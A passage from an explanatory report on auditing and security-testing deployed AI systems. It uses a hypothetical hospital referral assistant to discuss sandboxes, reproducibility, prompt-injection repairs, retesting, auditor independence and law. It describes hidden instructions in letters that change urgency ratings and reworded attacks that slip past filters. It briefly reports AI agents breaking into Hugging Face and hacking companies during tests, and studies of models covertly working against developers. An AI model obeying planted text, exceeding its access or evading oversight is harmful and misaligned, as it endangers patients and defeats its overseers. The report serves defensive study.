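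British regulators have a separate scheme for AI. RegTech Analyst's *FCA launches AI Live Testing to boost AML innovation* (2025) describes plans for the Financial Conduct Authority and firms to evaluate AI systems together, with anti-money-laundering controls among the likely uses. The scheme is more like a joint trial of new products than a simulated attack.

### The health laboratories that were planned

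*A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah and colleagues, JAMA, 2024) proposed laboratories that would test medical AI for many American hospitals and developers. The Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, took up the plan and in 2024 drafted rules for certifying the laboratories. A laboratory could test a product on patient data from several health systems, which a small clinic could not assemble alone.

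Critics, including some members of Congress, objected that large hospitals and technology companies might judge their smaller competitors. By late 2025 no nationwide network was operating. The coalition had turned towards guidance, and it and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, had published advice on using AI responsibly.

| Scheme | What members share | Where a test starts | Does it cover attacks on AI systems? |
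|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's Sandbox | Guidance, introductions and case studies | The deployer's own list of risks | Yes, if the deployer chooses that risk |
| Threat-led tests of banks | A method, recognition between authorities and sometimes a pooled test | Intelligence on real attackers | Only if the AI supports a function under test |
| Planned US health laboratories | Patient data and testing staff | The product's claimed medical use | They were for AI, but mainly for its accuracy and fairness |

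A hospital that wants to know whether a false letter can mislead its AI assistant would need the laboratories' shared data, the banks' knowledge of attackers and the Sandbox's experience of testing whole AI applications.

### Why two testers get different scores

Firms that share a test also need to run it in the same way. The AI safety institutes of the US, the UK and Singapore found out how hard this is in late 2024, when they gave the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, the same public tests. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the scores:

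| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, first run | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| School mathematics, after the teams compared code | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

In mathematics, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the US and Singapore used the same examples. Their scores still differed by 6.5 percentage points. The teams traced the difference to how long they let the model's answers be and how their software picked out the final answer. They found this only by sharing their code and reading the transcripts together, which rival testing firms may refuse to do.

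The reading comprehension scores differed because the US team chose to spend longer improving its prompts and had the model reason before answering, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions. All the scores are correct, but they measure different things. Security test results would differ in the same way if one firm spent a week improving its attacks and another used them unchanged.

The institutes suggest that testers agree on methods in advance and record every setting. Singapore has also proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, to make benchmark and red-teaming results easier to reproduce and compare, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*.

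Small differences matter most when a contract sets a strict limit. Suppose two firms send the same 400 letters with hidden instructions through the referral assistant, and the hospital accepts at most four changes in urgency. One firm's software reads the urgency field, while the other's searches the summary for the word "urgent" and so counts "not urgent" as a successful attack. If the assistant fails on three letters and correctly writes "not urgent" in two others, the first firm counts three failures and passes it, while the second counts five and fails it.

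## Fixing what was found and testing again

An audit doesn't make a hospital safer until someone fixes what the auditor found, and organisations fix AI vulnerabilities less often than other kinds. Cobalt, which sells penetration tests, publishes figures from its customers' systems. Business Wire's *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities* reports that in 2025 these customers had fixed 21 per cent of the serious vulnerabilities in their generative AI applications, compared with 69 per cent of serious vulnerabilities overall. Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* reports that the AI figure rose to 38.4 per cent in 2026, still the lowest for any type of system the company tests.

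The repair time also rose, from 19 days in 2025 to 36 days in 2026. Cobalt thinks customers have finished the easy repairs and started on harder ones. That is plausible, but slower work could also explain the increase. The comparison is rough because Cobalt's *State of LLM Application Security Report* gives the 19 days as a mean, while the later article calls it a median. Neither figure includes unfixed vulnerabilities or shows how many repairs later failed.

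In *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, Cobalt's chief technology officer says that many AI vulnerabilities stay open because they lie in the model, which a customer's security staff often can't change. Automated repair may not help much yet, since *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that AI repair agents had more trouble with vulnerabilities that involve a language model's behaviour than with ordinary ones. Even in ordinary software, repairs lag behind discoveries. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI-assisted vulnerability research, reports that software maintainers had fixed 506 of the 2,118 vulnerabilities (24 per cent) that one programme, Patch the Planet, reported to them.

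### Five ways to repair one vulnerability

Suppose an auditor hides a sentence worded as an update to the referral rules in 400 referral letters, and the assistant marks a routine case as urgent in 12 of them. Singapore AISI advises testers to use logs and tests of single components to find which part needs fixing. The hospital and its suppliers then have five main options. The times below are rough guesses.

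| Repair | Who can make it | Time | Cost in usefulness | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | Model developer, or anyone running a model with published weights | Months | The model may ignore genuine requests in letters | New wordings that still work |
| Add a filter | Vendor | Days to weeks | Some genuine letters get held up | Reworded attacks; false claims that contain no instruction |
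| Limit tools and data | Vendor and hospital | Weeks | Less automation; less complete summaries | A misleading summary |
| Require human approval | Hospital, with changes to the vendor's software | Days to weeks | Nurses' time | Errors that nurses miss |
| Withdraw the urgency suggestion | Hospital or vendor | Hours to days | Nurses have to sort every letter themselves | A summary that still makes the case sound urgent |

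Retraining can greatly reduce successful attacks. *ResumeShield* (2026), a study of hidden instructions in CVs, says that training provides the strongest evidence that a model can learn to separate instructions from data. But the hospital's vendor probably rents its model, and *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) notes that retraining may be difficult when customers can access a model only through the developer's interface.

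Retraining can also make the model less useful. In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that resist hidden instructions still process the text around them properly. In one example, the model had to list the universities in a document that contained the question "What state is Stanford University in?" A model that answered "California" had obeyed the planted question, one that left Stanford out had ignored it, and one that included Stanford in its list had correctly treated it as data.

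Hermon and colleagues define security as the share of cases in which the model didn't obey the planted text, and fidelity as the share in which the model didn't ignore that text. Without special training, Llama 3.3 70B scored 47.8 per cent for security and 96.5 per cent for fidelity. A version trained to resist injection scored 99.3 per cent for security but only 71.0 per cent for fidelity. A model trained this way might leave out a genuine request that the nurse needs to see, such as "please repeat the blood test before the appointment" in a referral letter. The tests used fixed attacks and covered translation, editing, and finding or counting names, so the rates for summaries may differ.

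The vendor may get some of the benefit by changing a setting. When Hermon and colleagues set models to reason at length before answering, security rose by 12.6 percentage points on average and fidelity fell by only 0.9. However, longer reasoning costs more and takes more time.

A filter is quicker to add, but David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Using a second language model as the filter doesn't fully solve the problem, since hidden text can mislead that model too. Filters also stop genuine letters. Suppose 20 of the hospital's 100,000 letters a year contain an attack, and a filter catches 90 per cent of those but also stops 1 per cent of the rest. It would catch 18 attacks and hold up about 1,000 genuine referrals, some of them urgent.

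The vendor could limit the assistant's tools and data by following a rule David C recommends, that a model processing information from someone should have no more privileges than that person has. An outside clinic can't change the waiting list or read the hospital's records, so the assistant shouldn't be able to either while it reads the clinic's letter. Ordinary software could show the nurse the patient's record next to the summary. The restriction would also stop the namesake search from leaking records through the return copy, because the summary would no longer draw on them. But the assistant could no longer check the letter against the record, and a hidden instruction could still distort the summary.

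The hospital already requires a nurse to approve each urgency rating, but on busy days nurses approve 20 summaries with one click. The vendor could remove bulk approval and show the original letter beside each summary. If this added a minute per letter, 100,000 letters a year would take about 1,670 more hours of nurses' time.

David C says that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. The hospital can still keep the rest of the assistant, though. It could switch off the urgency suggestion immediately, have the vendor limit the assistant's privileges over the following weeks, and restore the suggestion only if new tests go well.

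### Whether anyone can fix prompt injection for good

David C argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix because language models have no boundary between instructions and data. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using its privileges on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He also points out that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after the technique was discovered, and fears a similar wave of breaches if companies build AI into their products without planning for prompt injection. CyberScoop reports that some independent researchers and AI companies also think the problem may never be fully solved.

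Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a mathematical argument for this view. They consider a detector that looks at a model's internal representation of a piece of text and guesses whether it came from a trusted source. If half of the text is trusted, the lowest possible error rate is:

error = ½ × (1 − TV)

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the representations of trusted and untrusted text differ. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. With a TV of 0.98, even the best possible detector would be wrong 1 per cent of the time. Pant and colleagues prove that the two kinds of text overlap when they enter the model, because both contain the same words. For the later stages, where the model decides what to do, they assume an overlap, which a critic could dispute.

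Their result also doesn't apply to systems in which something outside the model controls the tools, or to models built with an enforced separation. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists several ways researchers might build such a separation, including marking blocks of text that the model can read but never obey. David C's argument is therefore strongest against today's models. Even a perfect separation wouldn't stop attacks that rely on false information, such as an invented weight loss, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out.

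If the vendor has retrained the model or added a filter, the auditor should report the risk as reduced and give the new attack success rate. If the vendor has instead added a fixed rule to the waiting-list software, the auditor can test the rule and close the finding about unapproved changes if the rule works.

### How a finding expires

A repair that works today can fail after a change to any part of the system:

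- A new model version may follow a hidden sentence that the old version ignored.
- Changed instructions may tell the assistant to give more weight to safety warnings, which makes an attacker's false warning more effective.
- New data may include a folder of referral rules that outside clinics can edit.
- New users may include patients who refer themselves, so an attacker no longer has to pose as a clinic or alter its letter.

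New model versions are often harder to attack. *JailMeter* (2026) tried 11 known jailbreak methods on 12 models and found that they generally worked less well on newer models. But there are exceptions, such as the prompts that newer versions of ChatGPT got wrong at the Stanford event. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) found that a minor update to one model was easier to jailbreak overall than the previous version, though it resisted one category of harmful request slightly better. Franco used a different attacking model for the update, which may explain part of the difference.

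Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit conclusion should state the conditions it depends on and lapse when they no longer hold. For the referral assistant, a conclusion about hidden instructions might depend on a particular model version and filter setting, and on letters coming only from clinics. If the hospital lets patients refer themselves, that conclusion lapses until someone tests the assistant again. A conclusion about which of the vendor's employees can change the assistant's instructions would still hold.

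Under this proposal, auditors would review slow-changing matters such as management once or twice a year, and again after major releases and incidents, while software would continuously monitor settings and behaviour. Brundage and colleagues admit that there is no agreement on how big a change should trigger a new review. If every small change counted, a vendor that updates its product weekly would never have a valid audit, but a vendor allowed to decide for itself would have a reason to call most changes minor.

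*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) suggests three kinds of change that should trigger action by model providers. A large shift in a model's abilities or refusals would require a full re-evaluation, a measurable drift in its answers would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as the instructions, filters or tools would require public disclosure within a set time. When a component changes, a hospital should ask for more than disclosure, because a new tool permission can create a vulnerability without changing the model's answers.

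### A routine for retesting

The auditor's 12 successful letters should become regression tests, which check whether an old fault has come back. The vendor should rerun them after every change, before the new version handles real patients. One pass proves little, because a model's answers vary. If an attack used to work 20 per cent of the time and the repair did nothing, the attack would still have about a 33 per cent chance of failing five times in a row. It would have to fail 14 times in a row to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

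*RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language models safely, recommends testing each update on both a permanent regression set and a fresh set. It also gives a simple measure of how much the system's behaviour has changed:

D = the probability that the old and new versions choose different outcomes for the same request

Suppose the old and new versions of the assistant each give the wrong urgency for 12 of the 400 letters, but a different 12. The attack success rate is 3 per cent for both versions, even though they disagree on 24 letters. D, the share of letters on which they disagree, is therefore 6 per cent, and someone should read all 24. To find out how much of the 6 per cent is chance, the vendor can run the old version twice and compare the results. D doesn't count a summary that lost the word "sudden" but kept the same urgency, so a grader still has to check the content.

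The fresh letters are meant to catch repairs that work only against the known attacks, so the auditor should keep them secret from the vendor, as with a shared test. Once the vendor has used a letter to improve a repair, that letter becomes a regression test and the auditor needs to write a replacement.

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) recommends grouping tests by type of risk and blocking an update if any group falls below its agreed limit. Otherwise, better performance on ordinary letters could hide worse performance on attacks. Chishti and colleagues tried this with 25 programming prompts on seven Claude models. One model wrote a database function that passed every test, but the version it wrote the next day failed a security test. They suspect an unannounced change to the model, but ran each prompt only three to five times, so the difference could have been chance.

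Between audits, the hospital and the vendor can look for signs of an attack in progress. David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool use, because attackers usually need several attempts to get an attack right. A clinic that sends five nearly identical letters in a week, or a series of rejected changes to the waiting list, would be worth investigating.

### When nobody tells the hospital

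A hospital can't retest an AI system after a change it doesn't know about. Abraham and Bucknall examined the public documents and interfaces of nine AI developers. All nine dated or numbered their model versions, but only two flagged safety-relevant changes in their release notes. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one covered by the developer's published safety tests. The study covered only public information, so some developers may warn business customers privately.

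A model can change while its name stays the same. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten successive releases over 19 months. The same model can also behave differently depending on who supplies it. Microsoft's Azure service adds content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own interface doesn't apply by default. If the vendor moves the referral assistant from one supplier to the other, the old test results may no longer apply.

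Outsiders can detect some changes themselves. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly asks a model for a single word and checks whether the probabilities behind its answer have shifted. The researchers monitored 189 connections to models every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Two companies they contacted said they couldn't share details. The method costs an estimated $0.14 a year, but it works only if the supplier reveals the probabilities. It also can't show whether a change has made the referral assistant less secure.

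Notice of a model change has to pass from the model developer to the vendor and then to the hospital, so the hospital should cover notice in its contract with the vendor. The contract could require the vendor to use one specified version of the model, give 30 days' notice before changing the model, instructions, filters or tools, and provide a test copy of the new version. The hospital should also tell the vendor and the auditor when it adds new documents or new kinds of user.

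Staying on one version of the model gives the hospital time to test, but the hospital misses any security improvements in the meantime, and developers eventually retire old models. The developer might also change a filter without changing the model's version number, so the vendor should still run some regression tests every week. The contract needs an exception for emergencies. If criminals are already using an attack, the vendor should install the fix immediately, tell the hospital the same day and run the full set of tests afterwards.

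## Who pays auditors, who checks them and what the law requires

Suppose the referral assistant's vendor chooses its own auditor and pays it $60,000 for each annual audit. If the auditor expects four more years of work, it would lose $240,000 in fees if a harsh report drove the client away. It can protect that income without lying, by giving way in a dispute over severity or spending a day less on the part of the product that looks weakest.

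### How auditors come to depend on their clients

The best-known case is Enron, a US energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions of dollars from Enron in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, say Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client. In 2002 the US Congress banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect audit firms, but companies still pay their own auditors.

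According to CNBC (2026), Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for the staff who will test its safeguards from inside the company. NPR reports that Accenture has a separate deal to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published that month, says such evaluators should have no other significant business with the company. If the promotion deal counts as significant, Accenture fails that condition. Anthropic has said there is no settled way to fund this work and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

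An auditor can depend on a company without taking its money. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, says it takes no payment from AI companies. But it has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with them, because it works with unreleased models and gets some computing power for free. It also shares a building with some AI company staff, and some of its own staff have close friends or partners at those companies.

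Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. That may be true, but strict rules would also exclude many of the people who can do the work. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that anyone with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies.

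Evaluators have tried to address conflicts of interest through the voluntary standard AEF-1, which asks them to disclose any they have. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. A longer disclosure form could cover these. He also objects that the standard can't stop an evaluator from worrying about whether the company will invite it back. Disclosure can't remove that worry as long as the company decides who gets access.

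### Remedies, and whether a small vendor could use them

| Remedy | How it reduces the conflict | Effect on a small vendor | Effect when auditors are scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | The fund chooses and pays the auditor | Affordable if others contribute | One audit can serve many hospitals |
| Payment by the buyer | The hospital chooses the auditor | No direct fee, but perhaps many separate audits | Hospitals compete for the same people |
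| Payment by an insurer | The insurer loses money if the auditor misses something | Works if the insurer covers many of its customers | The insurer may settle for a questionnaire |
| Assignment by a regulator | The vendor can't shop for a lenient auditor | Same fee, unless the state pays | The regulator may have nobody suitable to send |
| Cooling-off periods | The auditor can't move straight to a job with the vendor | Little cost | Some of the few qualified people become unavailable |
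| Accreditation | A careless auditor can lose its licence | Somewhat higher fees | Strict entry rules reduce supply |
| A body that audits auditors | Inspectors repeat some of the work | A small levy | The inspectors need the same rare skills |

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the largest AI companies each pay 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, roughly $10 million to $50 million, into a common fund. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and choose the assessors. Under the same formula, the referral assistant's vendor, which rents its model, would owe only $100 a year if it spent $200,000 a year on equipment. The money for a sector audit would have to come from elsewhere, such as the hospitals. Forty hospitals could split the cost of a $60,000 audit by paying $1,500 each.

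The best evidence that payment rules matter comes from pollution audits. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had some of their readings repeated. Auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. The researchers made these changes together, so we can't tell how much each one helped. A search for unknown vulnerabilities in an AI system is also harder to repeat than a pollution reading.

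When the buyer pays, the auditor has less reason to please the vendor, but the hospital isn't neutral either. Managers who have promised savings from the assistant may not want to hear that it needs six months of repairs. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods and accreditation. They also want public buyers to demand audits of the largest developers, with stricter requirements for health and defence. A national health service could insist on audits far more easily than a single clinic.

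Insurers have paid for inspections before. Koivula and Tlaie trace Germany's TÜV inspection bodies to a brewery's boiler explosion in 1865, after which more than 20 entrepreneurs formed an association to inspect and insure boilers. Suppose a hospital has a 2 per cent chance each year of a $1 million claim caused by its AI assistant, and an audit would halve that chance. The hospital's insurer would save an average of $10,000 a year, too little to justify a $60,000 audit. If it insured 40 hospitals with the same assistant, one audit could save it $400,000 a year, well over what the audit cost.

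But an insurer only cares about harm that leads to a claim. A patient who waited too long because of a false letter may never find out, so the insurer has little reason to pay anyone to look for that attack.

None of these remedies creates more auditors. If 200 vendors each needed a 300-hour audit every year, and one auditor could do 1,500 hours, the sector would need 40 full-time auditors who understood both AI security and hospitals. Brundage told Kahn (2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*) that audit firms, penetration testers, nonprofits and academics could form mixed teams. An accreditation scheme for hospital audits could license a team with a security tester and a triage nurse, so that no one person needs both skills. Singapore, which accredited its first AI testing firms in October 2026, could add a specialism in health or finance.

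Cooling-off periods can also be narrow. A rule that bars people who leave a vendor from auditing it for two years still lets them audit its 199 competitors, whereas a ban on auditing any AI product would waste scarce knowledge.

Brundage and colleagues also want a body that can inspect auditors and withdraw their accreditation. It wouldn't need to repeat much of their work. If it rechecked one audit in 20 at random, a firm that did 30 careless audits in a year would have about a 79 per cent chance of having at least one rechecked. AI models hacked real companies during Irregular's tests, and in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular says it has no "current open issues". An independent inspection body could have told Irregular's other customers whether that was true.

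### The market in late 2026

Evaluators have started to attract more funding, but they are still tiny compared with the companies they examine. CNBC reports that METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Vals AI, which measures how well models do industry-specific work, grew from eight employees to about 30 this year and raised $40 million. CNBC describes Vals AI's tests as measures of performance, so a hospital couldn't rely on them to show whether a model resists attack.

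The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. It studies audits and promotes standards but doesn't carry out audits. According to Kahn, it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. Its funders include Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that writes its own standards and would benefit if more companies had to meet them. AVERI has also accepted donations from current and former employees of AI companies, but not from executives.

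Critics see too many ties between evaluators, their funders and the industry. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, points to people who have moved between evaluators, AI companies and charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that others have attacked evaluators over the same links. Shared funders don't prove that a report is wrong, but they make it more likely that several evaluators will worry about the same risks, which are unlikely to include hidden text in referral letters.

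In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. On 16 November OpenAI named its first four assessors, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, to find out whether models covertly work against their developer and whether its safeguards would notice.
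- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Many AI safety researchers think this falls short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can often approve team members and choose whom they interview.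 OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to widen the arrangements.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI gives the assessor some protection. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms, under which OpenAI can remove confidential information from a report but can't remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned in a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. A hospital's auditor could ask the vendor for the same right.

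All four projects concern models and OpenAI's own safeguards. None of them will examine a product in a hospital, bank or waterworks.

### The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, which examined the incident from outside.

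*OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes posts in which Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He says that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes he was actually fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (KJZZ, 2026) reports that Balesni was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and that he denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. All three researchers warned that the dismissals would frighten their former colleagues.

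OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear rules on sensitive information. Its statement, in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, adds that the breach went beyond what the three described in their public letter. OpenAI says it has never dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns and remains committed to outside assessors. It generally keeps employment matters private, so it hasn't published its evidence, and outsiders can't tell which account is right without it.

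Auditors learn a great deal from interviews, and a vendor's engineer who isn't sure what she may say will probably say less. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which may discourage people from making contact. Koivula and Tlaie propose a protected channel for assessors to report interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate. The audit contract could give the vendor's staff the same protection and list the subjects they are free to discuss.

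### What the law requires, and of whom

| Rule | Whom it mainly concerns | Does it require an outside assessor? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of the most capable models with annual revenue above $500 million | Yes | From 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Independent verification organisations | It sets up a framework for them | Signed September 2026 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | It creates a state registry of them | Signed September 2026 |
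| White House accord | The six companies that signed it | It encourages one, but is voluntary | 29 September 2026 |
| EU AI Act, listed high-risk uses | Developers, with some duties for deployers | Usually not | From 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, AI in regulated products | Developers | Yes, if the product's own rules require one | From 2 August 2028 |
| US medical device law | Makers of connected devices | No, but the regulator reviews the evidence | Since March 2023 |

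MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) says that the Illinois law requires large developers to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. The law doesn't cover the referral assistant's vendor, which is far too small. The two California laws deal with the people who check AI companies. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require the federal government to license similar organisations. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which helped draft the bill, told CNBC that evaluators who rely on large AI companies for revenue might otherwise start "rubber-stamping stuff".

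The EU's AI Act reaches much further into hospitals, banks and utilities. It lists high-risk uses of AI, and developers of systems for those uses have to protect them against attacks such as manipulated inputs and poisoned training data. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law delayed them. For most of the listed uses, Article 43 of the Act lets developers assess their own systems, contrary to Kahn's statement that high-risk systems need an external assessment before they go on the market. The main exception to self-assessment is biometric systems, such as face recognition, which need an outside assessor if the developer hasn't fully applied the official European standards.

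In the EU, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually counts as a medical device of at least medium risk, so its developer needs approval from a notified body, a private assessor that a government has authorised. The developer chooses and pays the assessor, so the conflict of interest remains, but the government can withdraw the assessor's authorisation.

In the US, section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers medical devices that run software and can connect to the internet. Their makers have to provide updates and give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a list of the software components and a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, including coordinated disclosure. In its guidance, the FDA asks for penetration tests and for details of how independent the testers were. It says a third party may be needed in some cases, but the law doesn't require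 one.

### Systems that nobody has to audit

The next table applies the EU rules to some of the systems discussed earlier. The answers are a likely reading of the Act, and small differences in a product could change them.

| System | High-risk under the AI Act? | Outside assessor required? |
|---|---|---|
| Referral assistant that suggests an urgency | Probably, as a medical device | Probably |
| The same assistant without the urgency suggestion | Probably not | No |
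| Assistant that reviews money-laundering alerts | Probably not | No |
| Assistant that ranks alarms about water pressure | Probably, as a safety component | No |
| System that decides who is eligible for benefits | Yes | No |
| Research tool for a law firm | No | No |

The first two rows show that legal categories can be a poor fit for security risks. A vendor that removed the urgency suggestion might no longer need an outside assessor, even though the namesake search would still leak just as many records. Something similar could happen in the US, where some software that advises clinicians isn't a medical device if they can check the basis for its advice. The vendor could show each letter next to its summary, which would help the nurse, and then argue that the device rules don't apply.

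Even where the law requires an outside assessor, the assessor may not test for prompt injection. A notified body may spend most of its time on documents and quality procedures. Large EU banks must undergo tests based on real attackers, but those tests may not cover an AI assistant. The anti-money-laundering assistant, the law firm's research tool and a plain summariser of letters will get an independent security audit only if a customer, an insurer or the vendor wants one.

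### The case against mandatory audits

A compulsory audit would cost small vendors proportionally more. A $60,000 audit is 3 per cent of annual revenue for a vendor that earns $2 million, and 0.006 per cent for one that earns $1 billion. Some vendors would leave the market, and hospitals would have fewer products to choose from. A law can exempt small companies, as Illinois does, but a company with 15 employees may handle the letters of 40 hospitals. A better threshold would depend on how many people the system affects and what it can do to them. Hospitals could share the cost, or the state could pay for audits of the smallest vendors.

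Large AI companies might welcome rules that their smaller rivals can't afford. Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the two California laws. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute argues in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that such companies have commercial reasons to support safety rules while cheaper models threaten their position, though he thinks many of their views are sincere. Experts quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) also suspect the two companies of trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Large developers therefore shouldn't write the audit criteria. But audits can also help small firms compete. A hospital may trust a good independent report on a product from a vendor it has never heard of, and without one it might buy from a well-known company such as Microsoft instead.

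Box-ticking is harder to prevent. Once a law requires an audit, many vendors will look for the cheapest one that satisfies it, and auditors will compete to provide it. An auditor could confirm that the vendor has a written policy on prompt injection without testing the system with a false letter. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own tests and change them as problems emerge. That makes a checklist less useful to vendors, but it makes two auditors' results harder to compare and gives vendors better grounds to complain if they fail.

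A weak audit may be worse than none if it persuades a hospital to stop looking for security problems. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed weaknesses in GPT-5.5's safeguards, but the UK's AI Security Institute couldn't properly test the final version. Someone who knew only that the institute had tested GPT-5.5 might assume it had checked the fixes. A law can reduce this danger by requiring auditors to publish what they couldn't examine, although a busy hospital manager may still read only that the system passed.

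Supporters of a mandate reply that voluntary audits leave too much power with the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power", and that only a law can change that. This argument applies most strongly to the largest developers, because an evaluator who refuses OpenAI's terms gets no access. A small vendor has less power, since a group of 40 hospitals can refuse to buy its product until an auditor they choose has tested it.

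The shortage of qualified auditors is the best argument for phasing in mandatory audits. If every AI vendor in health, finance and utilities needed an audit next year, most would end up with auditors who had no experience in their sector. A first mandate could cover only systems that can act without human approval or that influence who gets urgent care, money or benefits, then expand as more teams qualify.
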